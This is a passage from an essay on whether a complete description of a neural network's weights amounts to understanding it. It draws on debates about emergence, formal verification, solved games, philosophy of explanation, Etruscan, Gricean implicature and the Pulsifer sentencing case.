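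A language model's answer may owe its structure to the model's training text. In an extreme case, a model could have a separate internal setting for every regularity in that text. It would perform well, but no description of how it did so would be shorter than a list of those settings. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that test scores cannot establish emergence in a language model, even if they rise suddenly. Researchers have to look inside the model for coarse-grained variables.

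OthelloGPT is one of the more promising candidates for emergence. Researchers trained this small transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had apparently formed an internal representation of the board. Others argued that the representation was a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose legal moves, so they leave open whether this is a case of emergence.

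The requirement for a shorter description is ambiguous. The description can be one that scientists use to predict the system, or one that the system itself uses to do its job. Fluid dynamics is only the first kind, because scientists use it to predict how water flows but the water does not use it. OthelloGPT might use a shorter description that nobody has found yet, but a person would need to have that description to understand the model.

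### Emergence from cooperation between neurons

Havlík uses a weaker criterion, arguing that neural networks are genuinely emergent because they consist of many simple parts that interact nonlinearly, and the whole gains abilities that none of the parts has. In his view, the ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole model, not to any neuron or layer. He also calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that nobody can work out analytically what the model can do from the behaviour of every neuron, or work out what the neurons do from the model's abilities.

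He borrows Bedau's idea of a property that only simulation can reveal, but prefers the term "realisation", since people find out what a network can do by making it happen. He also stresses how sensitive networks are. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can have as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

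This finding is about training, so it helps to explain why forecasting a model's abilities is hard, but the sufficiency claim concerns a finished model with known weights. The "exclusive or" network also weakens the argument. Its simple parts interact nonlinearly, and the whole does something that neither hidden unit does. By Havlík's standard this behaviour should be emergent, but a reader can derive it from the parts in about a minute. If nobody can do the same for a large model, the reason must be something besides emergence, such as the model's size or the lack of any simple pattern to find.

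Havlík compares networks to gases. Physicists found laws relating the pressure, temperature and volume of a gas before they could explain those laws in terms of molecules, and philosophers still argue about whether thermodynamics follows completely from the behaviour of molecules. He takes this as a reason to doubt that anyone could deduce a network's abilities from its neurons. But the gas laws are also a good example of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because physicists who could not derive them from molecules could still use them to predict how a gas would respond to heating. So people can sometimes understand a behaviour that they cannot derive from the parts.

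### Abilities that appear in larger models

Machine learning researchers usually use "emergent" differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. Performance stays close to chance until the models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. The paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences.

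Addition is the standard example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports how well different sizes of GPT-3 added three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion adjustable numbers were right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. But the loss on ordinary text falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. The paper compares this difference to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any single day.

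A model's failure at one size also may not predict how a larger model will do. In one test, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw only one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later scored above chance with 540 billion adjustable numbers.

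This definition compares one model with another, whereas Wimsatt's compares a whole with its parts, so a property can meet one definition and not the other. A large heap of sand will tip a scale with a weight on the other side, and a small heap will not. This difference between heaps doesn't make tipping the scale emergent in Wimsatt's sense, because it depends only on mass, which is the sum of the masses of the grains. Conversely, Havlík points out that if engineers had only ever built large models, they would never have seen small ones lack certain abilities, but those abilities would still arise from the network in the same way.

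### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and mistakes on different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Three made-up models show how this can make steady improvement look sudden.

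| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The first model gets most digits right but few whole answers, so it looks as if it can hardly add. From the first row to the last, accuracy on single digits rises by a little more than half, while accuracy on whole answers rises about tenfold. The number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the improvement on single digits. Someone who looked only at the middle column might think that the last model had acquired a new ability.

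Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes are not really independent, but they tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also asked more questions, since a model that is right once in a thousand times will probably score zero on a hundred-question test. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

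"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that people had reported there appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The paper also creates the effect deliberately, by giving image-recognition networks credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. Under that rule, networks that improved gradually seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

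Wei and colleagues had already suspected that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models that still scored close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues can answer that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. They claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have any.

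A property can grow gradually as models get larger and still depend on how the parts are organised. A network that adds correctly 33% of the time does something that none of its neurons can do, even if its accuracy rose smoothly with size. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports Schaeffer's broader claim that researchers have no evidence that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. The experiments do not support this claim, because they show only that performance can grow gradually.

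### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness of the jumps as contested. The most detailed account of the arguments is *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), which they have since updated with newer work. They object that counting corrections is a strange way to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 needs only one correction but is wrong by 7,000.

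Some jumps also remain when researchers use smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at many points during training. On two large multiple-choice exams, they measured both whether the model chose the correct option and the probability it assigned to that option. By both measures, performance began to improve only once the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring but reports sudden changes in continuous measurements taken inside small models.

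Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models on twelve tests and found no sharp jumps in performance, only gradual changes that were not always improvements. However, the models came from many developers and differed in design and training, so jumps at different sizes could have blurred together in the overall trend.

According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on tasks such as counting, with different random starting points. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size, as is normal with very expensive models, could see a sudden jump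 or a gentle slope depending on luck.

The way tests are scored probably explains many of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all of them. Berti and colleagues agree with Krakauer and colleagues that a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They prefer to ask whether researchers can find a compact mechanism inside the model that accompanies the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism lets researchers ignore the individual weights. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have never been examined this way.

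### A dilemma about "emergent and not understood"

These definitions create a dilemma for anyone who says that a behaviour is both emergent and not understood, though none of their authors makes this argument.

If "emergent" means surprising, the claim that emergent behaviour is not understood is close to a tautology. A behaviour usually surprises experts because they had no account of it that they could have used to predict it. But people can come to understand something that once surprised them, as they did with the glider in Conway's Game of Life.

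If "emergent" means having a good coarse-grained description, then calling a behaviour emergent but not understood is close to a contradiction. To show that a behaviour is emergent in this sense, a researcher has to find at least part of the description. The researcher then partly understands the behaviour, because the description can be used to answer what-if questions. For example, someone who has discovered that gliders in the Game of Life move one cell diagonally every four steps already understands something about them. Researchers might, however, suspect that a behaviour has such a description before they find it.

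Bedau's definition also largely settles in advance whether emergent behaviour can be "not understood". Understanding, in the working sense, requires being able to reach an outcome by reasoning from an account of the system, and people cannot do this if they can learn the outcome only by simulating the system. The definition leaves open whether "not understood" means anything when no account shorter than the simulation exists.

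On Wimsatt's definition, which this report uses, an emergent property belongs to a whole, depends on how its parts are organised, and is not a property of any part alone. This leaves open whether anyone understands the property. The "exclusive or" network has an emergent property, and anyone who has followed the arithmetic understands it. A language model's ability to write a poem about bees in a particular metre is emergent in the same sense. Whether anyone understands that ability depends on whether their account of it correctly predicts what the model would do if something were different.

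## The argument that knowing the parts leaves nothing to understand

Critics who think there is nothing left to understand about neural networks rarely set out their reasoning in full. Anatol Wegner, a physicist by training, came close in the comments under an essay by Alberto Romero in The Algorithmic Bridge. Wegner wrote that people have an exact mathematical description of these networks, and that in any other natural science such a description "would be the end of the story". In the same discussion, a commenter called Mark pointed out that a trained model gets from inputs to outputs only by a series of matrix operations. He did not deny that there might be something more to it, but thought that "it should be possible to specify what that is in technical terms".

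Getting from "we have a complete description" to "we understand" takes several steps. The following is a reconstruction of the argument for the sufficiency claim, and neither commenter put it in this form:

1. We know all the parts of the network, their arrangement and the rules they follow.
2. These fix everything the network does.
3. Whatever follows from what we know, we know.
4. Whatever we know in this way, we understand.

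If all four premises are true, we understand everything the network does. Critics usually defend only the first two, which are about the network. The other two are about people, and the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

### Random choices and rounding errors

Someone with a complete inventory of a finished network knows its parts, and those parts determine what it does. This is true even though a chatbot chooses tokens randomly, because the weights determine the probabilities. Similarly, a person who rolls a loaded die can't predict which number will come up but may still understand how the loading works.

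One can also turn off the randomness. Mark ran the model Mistral-Nemo on his own computer and asked it to continue a story that began "It is a truth universally acknowledged". He set its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero, so that it always picked the most probable token. It gave the same continuation every time, which was the rest of the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* followed by what he called a rather dull summary of the romance.

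Rounding makes no difference to the argument either. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Hardware that varies the order can therefore produce slightly different results, but anyone who knows the order can reproduce them. People who say that nobody understands language models are not referring to these small differences.

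### Consequences that nobody has drawn

The claim that people know whatever follows from what they know is much harder to defend. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. This result follows from the rules of multiplication, which Fermat knew, but he believed the opposite.

Philosophers discuss this as "closure". Many accept that if a person knows one thing, knows that a second follows from it, and believes the second for that reason, then the person knows the second too. The argument about neural networks depends on a much stronger principle, that people know the consequences of what they know even if they have never noticed them. By that standard, every child who has learned the rules of arithmetic knows all the theorems that follow from them.

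A critic could reply that people often know things they have never consciously worked out. For example, most people know that 7 times 3,000 is less than 30,000, though they have probably never thought about it. This use of "know" is reasonable because they could answer as soon as someone asked, but it doesn't extend to answers that would take centuries to work out.

Chess shows how large the gap can be. The rules fit on a page. A theorem that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 implies that White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a way to find out by listing every possible continuation of the game and working backwards from the ends. He estimated that there were about 10^120 continuations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need more than 10^94 years to check them all,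 although a proof might need only a small fraction of them. So far, computers have solved positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

People who know the rules of chess know all the parts of the game, and these parts fix the result of perfect play. A neural network differs in that anybody can calculate its output for one particular input by running it, but this is more like working out the legal moves in one position. Finding the result of perfect play is more like answering a question about all inputs at once, such as whether any message would lead a chatbot to give out a certain person's phone number.

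### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

People sometimes support the claim that nobody can understand large networks by citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

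Suppose somebody had a procedure that could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". They could take a program P, keep it from printing anything, and add an instruction to print "yes" once P stops. The new program prints "yes" if and only if P eventually stops. So the procedure could also tell whether any given program eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

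Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size, because the theorem depends on programs that can run forever and such a network always finishes after a fixed number of operations. A language model also accepts only texts up to a certain length, so in principle one could try all of them. Trying them all would be infeasible in practice, but the theorem is about what is possible in principle. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that works for every program. People can completely understand particular programs, such as one that prints "yes" and stops.

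### Proving that a network will never do something

A different result does apply to networks whose units compute max(0, z), like the hidden units in the "exclusive or" network. It concerns the question of whether some input that meets certain conditions leads to an output that meets certain others.

One of these questions is whether the output of the "exclusive or" network can exceed 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network is small enough for a person to work this out by hand. There are infinitely many such inputs, but the bends in the units leave only two cases to check. Let s be the sum of the inputs, so that h1 always equals s.

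- If s is at most 1, then h2 is 0 and the output is s, which is at most 1.
- If s is above 1, then h2 is s − 1 and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is below 1.

So the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can be on either side of its bend, so n units can produce as many as 2^n cases.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that answering such questions is NP-complete. This means that a person can quickly check whether a proposed input does it, but a method that always found such an input quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

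Their argument turns a well-known kind of puzzle into a network. Imagine a host who has to satisfy a long list of demands, each of which mentions three people, such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". Let a, b and c be 1 for people on the guest list and 0 for people who are not. The formula 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c)) is then 1 if the guest list satisfies this demand and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes one such formula for each demand and adds up the results. Asking whether any input makes the total equal to the number of demands is the same as asking whether the host can please everyone. With 100 possible guests there are about 10^30 guest lists. (The full construction also needs some extra units to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

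Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this proof and repaired them. One flaw was that an input proposed as the answer might take an enormous number of digits to write down, which would make it slow to check. They showed that whenever an answer exists, a reasonably short one exists too. They also proved that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and even for networks in which each weight and bias has one of only three values, so the difficulty is not limited to huge models.

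This result is about the worst case, and people can do much better on particular networks. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 small networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units with a bend, so a proof could require checking up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. They split the problem into cases only when necessary and proved, for instance, that the networks would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

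People can therefore sometimes establish things about a network from its weights. But these researchers knew every component of the aircraft networks before they started, and still had to invent a method to learn something important about them. They wouldn't have needed the method if people automatically knew everything that followed from what they already knew.

### A proof that checkers is a draw

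Even if people did draw all the consequences, they would understand them only if knowing something by deriving it is enough to understand it. The game of checkers is a reason to doubt this.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. (Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project, is not the Schaeffer who studied emergent abilities.) Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team first worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Other programs then searched forwards from the start until they reached positions with known results, which took roughly 10^14 steps. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the project ran on dozens of computers over 18 years, with a break between 1996 and 2001 because the problem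 was still too hard.

People now know that checkers is a draw, and a program can play it without ever losing. But few would say they understand why. The proof does not help to determine whether checkers would still be a draw if players could decline a capture, or if each side started with one piece fewer. The only known way to find out is another long computation.

Hex makes a good comparison. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, and having an extra stone on the board never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then put a stone anywhere and follow that strategy from then on. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player can force a win.

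Anyone who follows this argument can see why the first player can force a win in Hex on a board of any size, and that the argument would fail if an extra stone could be a disadvantage. Yet nobody knows the winning moves on large boards. In checkers, by contrast, a program can play perfectly, but nobody can say why perfect play ends in a draw.

There may be no reason checkers is a draw beyond the fact that every attempt to win has an answer, but the proof doesn't establish that. *Checkers Is Solved* also claims that "Deep search implicitly uncovers knowledge". The team compared the program's main lines of play with human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis, so players could probably learn a lot from studying the results. But they would be looking for patterns and reasons, which they wouldn't need to do if having the proof were enough for understanding.

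### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a simpler example in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). A board has a round hole and a square hole, each one inch wide. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one.

The square peg doesn't go through the round hole because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too big. The diagonal of its square face is about 1.33 inches, and the hole is only an inch across. But one could also describe the peg and the board as clouds of particles. A very powerful computer could then calculate every possible path of the particles in the peg and show that none of them takes the peg through the round hole.

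Putnam thought this calculation was either a terrible explanation or none at all, because it hides the features that matter among a vast number that do not. Someone who knows the geometrical explanation can tell that a steel peg of the same size would also get stuck, and that a peg of either material would pass through a round hole an inch and a half across, while someone with only the results of the calculation would have to run it again for each new case.

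Elliott Sober disagreed in "The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism" (1999). He argued that the particle account does explain why this particular peg gets stuck, and that some people have good reasons to want the details. For instance, an engineer might need to know why the wood is rigid. This seems right, but it doesn't rescue the sufficiency claim, which requires the full calculation to leave nothing to understand. Someone who read through every particle's path without noticing that the peg was too big would have missed the most useful thing to know about it.

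### Hofstadter's dominoes

The writer Douglas Hofstadter gave an example that is closer to a computer program. Physics World's *going loopy over consciousness*, a review of his book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), describes an imaginary computer made of toppling dominoes that finds the factors of whole numbers. Someone enters 641 and sets the dominoes falling, and at the end one particular domino is still standing. One can explain this by saying that the domino before it did not fall, nor did the one before that, but Hofstadter explains it by saying that 641 is prime.

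His explanation also covers numbers that were never entered, which the record of falling dominoes does not. If someone had entered 649 instead, the domino would have fallen, because 649 is 11 × 59. Anyone who knows what the machine tests for can work this out with pencil and paper.

Hofstadter draws a bolder conclusion, that abstract things such as numbers really do affect the small parts of the world. The reviewer agrees and sees "no escape from this argument". But the conclusion is fairly easy to avoid. Each domino stands or falls because of the dominoes next to it, and the number 641 does not push any of them. The builder arranged the dominoes so that whether the last one falls depends on whether 641 is prime. This dependence can be useful, even indispensable, for understanding the machine without being an additional force.

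The person who built the machine knew from the start that it tested for primes. Someone who found it unlabelled in a field could measure the position of every domino and work out what each one would do, but would still have to discover that the machine tests for primes. People who study a trained network are in a similar position, even if they trained it, because gradient descent, as Gyges describes it, produces a solution without an explanation of it.

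### Would an ideal calculator lack anything?

A critic could concede that people don't know all the consequences, but argue that an ideal calculator would. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Given the weights of a language model, such a being could work out the model's response to every possible text, and how any change to the weights would alter each response. On this view, calling the model's behaviour "not understood" means only that humans calculate too slowly to work it out.

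Much of this is correct, but people who say that something is not understood normally mean that no human understands it. An intellect like the one Laplace imagined could have worked out the tides in 1600 from the motions of the Earth, the Moon and the sea, but nobody understood the tides then. If an imaginary being's abilities could make such statements false, no scientist could ever truthfully say that a lawful process was not understood.

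Suppose the calculator only lists its results, so that for the dominoes it records which numbers leave the last one standing and which do not. The list is complete and correct, but if the calculator never notices that the numbers that leave it standing are the primes, it lacks something that Hofstadter has. If it does notice, it has found a short description that makes the list unnecessary. So an ideal calculator that lacks nothing must have found whatever short descriptions there are, and people may not have found them yet.

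The critic can fairly answer that the person calculating found them by thinking about the parts and needed no further information about the machine. This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who believes the dominoes contain something besides dominoes, but it grants that someone who knew the parts still had something to find.

### Unfinished mathematics

Another good reply is that a network is a mathematical object, and that people's ignorance about it is just unfinished mathematics. The result of chess under perfect play is also unknown, but people generally regard this as a large unsolved problem rather than a mystery. Describing neural networks in the same way would prevent a lot of the excitement about them.

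Most of what people do not know about networks is probably best described as unfinished mathematics. But unfinished mathematics is a kind of not understanding, so a critic who describes it this way has given up the claim that knowing the parts is sufficient for understanding. The remaining disagreement is about whether "mystery" is a suitable word, and the critics may well be right that it isn't.

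Wegner's comparison with the natural sciences also counts against his argument. In Isaac Newton's theory, the laws of motion and gravitation he published in 1687 describe exactly how three point-like bodies attract each other. In 1993 the physicist Cristopher Moore found by computer that three equal masses can follow one another forever around a figure of eight, and in 2000 the mathematicians Alain Chenciner and Richard Montgomery proved that this orbit exists. People were still learning what could happen under Newton's complete description three centuries after he published it.

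"Unfinished mathematics" is slightly too narrow a description, as the earlier example of a network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them shows. The weights contain no label that connects a pattern of pixels to snow, so a researcher who wants to predict which photographs will confuse the network needs to know something about photographs and winter as well as the weights. This ordinary knowledge of the world adds nothing to the network itself.

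### Naming what is missing

Mark's demand that people specify what is missing is reasonable. Romero answered it by asking him to specify in technical terms how consciousness emerges from brain activity. Mark replied, "What has consciousness got to do with it?" He was right to object, because we can ask how a network works without settling whether it has a mind.

A better answer is that a precise question can identify the missing knowledge. In chess, we can ask whether perfect play leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw without knowing the answer. For networks, researchers have sometimes found and described the missing piece, but they could have stated the question beforehand.

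Mark's experiment with *Pride and Prejudice* raises some questions of this kind. When he raised the temperature, the model began to vary the plot and the characters. At about 1.1, its output changed quickly from perfect English to "complete gibberish in a mixture of languages". At no temperature did it start a different story, and Mark asked, "Why not?" He meant the question as a criticism of the model's creativity, but it is also a good question about how the model works, and he asked it even though he could inspect every weight.

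Simple mathematics can explain part of what he saw. The program divides every token's score by a number called the temperature. Softmax then gives each token a probability proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the result. Suppose that one sensible token has a score of 18 and 50,000 senseless ones each have a score of 0. The table shows the total chance of picking a senseless token in this case.

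| Temperature | Chance of a senseless token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 1.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 86% |

Each senseless token is very improbable, but there are so many of them that their combined probability soon dominates as the temperature rises. Once the model has picked one, it also continues from a text that makes less sense. Someone who understands this can predict that a model with a much smaller vocabulary would, other things being equal, stay coherent up to a higher temperature. This supports the critics, because here some reasoning about the known parts does provide understanding.

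The calculation does not explain why the change came at about 1.1, or why the model never left *Pride and Prejudice*. Mark could run the model on another famous opening line to find out at what temperature its English collapses and whether it first begins a new story. To predict both results beforehand, he would need a more detailed account of the model, so what he lacks can be specified in technical terms.

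### Nothing besides the parts

These objections apply to the claims that people know every consequence of what they know and that they understand everything they can derive. It remains true that the parts are known and that they fix the network's behaviour, and none of the objections implies that a network contains an extra ingredient. Similarly, a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing how the game would end under perfect play, and a player who discovers a strong opening adds no rule to the game.

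Wegner complains that people who apply Anderson's "More Is Different" to artificial intelligence treat it as if Anderson had written "More is magic". The warning is fair, because even if nobody understands how a language model writes a poem, it doesn't follow that the model has a mind, a will, or some power that arithmetic could not produce. Wegner goes too far only when he concludes that a fixed mathematical function leaves nothing to find out. Fermat, for example, wrongly believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime, even though the number's factors are fixed.

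## Language and law: known sounds and grammar, unsettled meaning

One can also argue against the sufficiency claim by comparing a neural network to a law. Linguists know which sounds make up a statute's sentences and how grammar holds them together, but nobody thinks a linguist could decide a court case by describing them. Similarly, someone who can describe every weight and calculation in a language model may still not understand what the model does.

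If the comparison is sound, it counts against the idea that people know everything that follows from what they already know, and against the idea that they understand everything they know in this way. Whether it is sound depends on how much a law resembles a network. Language by itself is a simpler case to start with.

### Four levels of language

Linguists study language at several levels. Four of them matter here, and the question "Can you open the window?" illustrates them all.

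| Level | What it covers | In "Can you open the window?" |
|---|---|---|
| Phonology | How a language organises its sounds | Changing the first sound of "can" to an m makes a different word, "man" |
| Syntax | How words combine into phrases and sentences | Swapping the first two words turns the question into a statement |
| Semantics | What words and sentences literally mean | The speaker is asking whether the listener is able to open the window |
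| Pragmatics | What a speaker conveys by using a sentence in a particular situation | The speaker probably wants the listener to open the window |

A listener who answers a request with "Yes, I can" and stays in their chair has understood the literal meaning but missed the request. The levels affect each other, since changing the word order can change the meaning. But a person can know everything about a sentence at one level and still have questions about it at another.

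### Reading Etruscan aloud

People in central Italy spoke Etruscan from about the seventh century BC until Latin replaced it, around the first century AD. They wrote it in an alphabet adapted from Greek, so scholars know roughly how the words sounded. Linguists have also worked out much of the grammar, including five noun cases, which show a noun's role in the sentence. The main obstacle is vocabulary. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Etruscan Language*, scholars generally understand the letters, pronunciation and overall sentence structure, but not the meaning of many of the words. Someone who reads an Etruscan tablet aloud is a little like the man in Searle's Chinese Room, who handles symbols correctly without knowing what they mean.

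A lot of Etruscan writing survives, but most of it is not very informative. Estimates range from more than 10,000 inscriptions, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, to about 13,000. Most are very short and consist largely of names. No Etruscan histories or literature survive, according to the museum. While compiling a dataset for translation programs, Vico and Spanakis (*Larth*, 2023) found 2,891 examples with English translations in academic work. The longest text is a linen book that survives only because someone in Egypt used the cloth to wrap a mummy. It is probably a ritual calendar, but much of it remains untranslated. A bronze tablet of about 200 words, found in Cortona in 1992, may record a legal transaction.

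Etruscan's only known relatives are also extinct, and few of its texts have a version in another language, so scholars infer many meanings from context. For example, the word *avils* often appears next to a number on tombs, so it presumably relates to the dead person's age.

Sometimes the context is not enough. In 1848 somebody in Tuscania found a pair of dice marked with words instead of dots. The six words are θu, zal, ci, huθ, maχ and śa, pronounced roughly "thu", "tsal", "ki", "huth", "makh" and "sha". Other inscriptions show that θu, zal, ci and maχ mean one, two, three and five. So huθ and śa must be four and six, but these inscriptions don't settle which is which.

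Etruscan dice with dots usually have three and four on opposite faces. On the Tuscania dice, śa is opposite ci, the word for three, which suggests that śa means four. But an ancient Greek source reports that a district called Tetrapolis, or "four cities", was once called Hyttenia, which sounds rather like huθ, so huθ may be the word for four instead. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports that scholars have reached no consensus, and compares the dispute to the problem of getting a program to translate without any example translations.

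A person can therefore know how to pronounce śa, and know that it means either four or six, but still not know which age it gives on a child's tomb. This is a clear case of something "not understood". But scholars of Etruscan are short of evidence, and a long text with a Latin translation would solve many of their problems, whereas the developer of a neural network already has all of its numbers. So Etruscan shows that people can know a language's sounds and much of its grammar without knowing what all its words mean, but it does not show that something can remain to be understood even when the description is complete.

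### A reference that leaves something out

Even when people know the meaning of every word, they may have to work out the message. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a student who is applying for a job in philosophy. The teacher says only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The grammar is clear and both statements may be true, but a reader will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy.

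Grice called this an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. He thought that people normally expect each other to cooperate in a conversation, for example by giving enough information and keeping to the point. The reader of the reference can reason as follows:

- The teacher taught this student, and must know that the employer wants to hear about his philosophy.
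- If the teacher did not want to help at all, they would not have written a letter.
- So the teacher probably has an opinion that they are reluctant to write down, and the most likely one is that the student is no good.

Someone who understands this reasoning can predict when it would fail. If the student had applied to be a receptionist at a language school, the same two sentences would be a decent recommendation. If the teacher had added that the student was the best philosopher in his year, the implicature would disappear. A complete description of the grammar would not help anyone make these predictions, because they depend on the job and on what people expect from a reference.

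### *Pulsifer v. United States*

In conversation, people can ask what somebody meant, but judges often have to choose between two readings of a statute whose authors can no longer clarify it. The choice may determine how long somebody spends in prison.

Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine, and faced a minimum sentence of 15 years. A provision known as the "safety valve" requires judges to disregard such minimums for defendants who meet five conditions. The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) was about the condition that the defendant "does not have":

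- A: more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out any points from one-point offences
- B: a prior three-point offence, and
- C: a prior two-point violent offence

Federal sentencing guidelines generally assign one point for a past sentence of less than 60 days, two points for one between 60 days and 13 months, and three points for anything longer. Pulsifer had two three-point offences, which gave him A and B but not C.

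Pulsifer argued that only having all three items should rule a defendant out, or not (A and B and C). The government read the same words as a checklist, on which the defendant must not have A, must not have B and must not have C. The table below compares the two readings for several defendants, assuming that they meet the other four conditions.

| Defendant's record | Has | Combination reading | Checklist reading |
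|---|---|---|---|
| One one-point offence | none | eligible | eligible |
| Three non-violent two-point offences | A | eligible | not eligible |
| Pulsifer's two three-point offences | A, B | eligible | not eligible |
| One three-point offence and one violent two-point offence | A, B, C | not eligible | not eligible |

A defendant with three non-violent two-point offences has six points but no three-point offence and no violent offence. Because only A applies, the defendant can escape the minimum sentence on the combination reading but not on the checklist reading.

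Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Court's opinion, thought that grammar permitted both readings. The two sides had quoted the same dictionary definition of "and". People understand "don't drink and drive" as a warning against doing both together. But a patient told not to eat, drink and smoke for 12 hours before an operation would not assume that eating and drinking were fine as long as they didn't smoke. The two instructions have the same form, and people read them differently because they know what alcohol does to drivers and what food does to patients under anaesthetic. Kagan also doubted that writing "or" instead of "and" would have prevented the dispute, since lawyers could have argued about "or" in much the same way.

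The Court chose the checklist reading by six votes to three. Its main reason was that if only the combination of A, B and C ruled people out, Congress could have left A out of the statute without changing who was eligible. Anyone with B and C has a three-point offence and a two-point offence, which make at least five points, so they necessarily have A as well.

Pulsifer replied that some convictions, such as very old ones, add no points to a defendant's total. A defendant could then have an old three-point offence and a recent two-point violent offence, but a total of only two points. The majority answered that an offence that adds no points is not a three-point offence. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that judges first assign points to each offence and only afterwards leave some out of the total.

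The majority's other reason was that the combination reading would sometimes favour people with worse records. Someone with five violent three-point offences would be eligible, because none of them was a two-point offence, while someone with one three-point offence and one violent two-point offence would not. The Court thought that Congress intended to separate more serious offenders from less serious ones, and that only the checklist reading does this properly.

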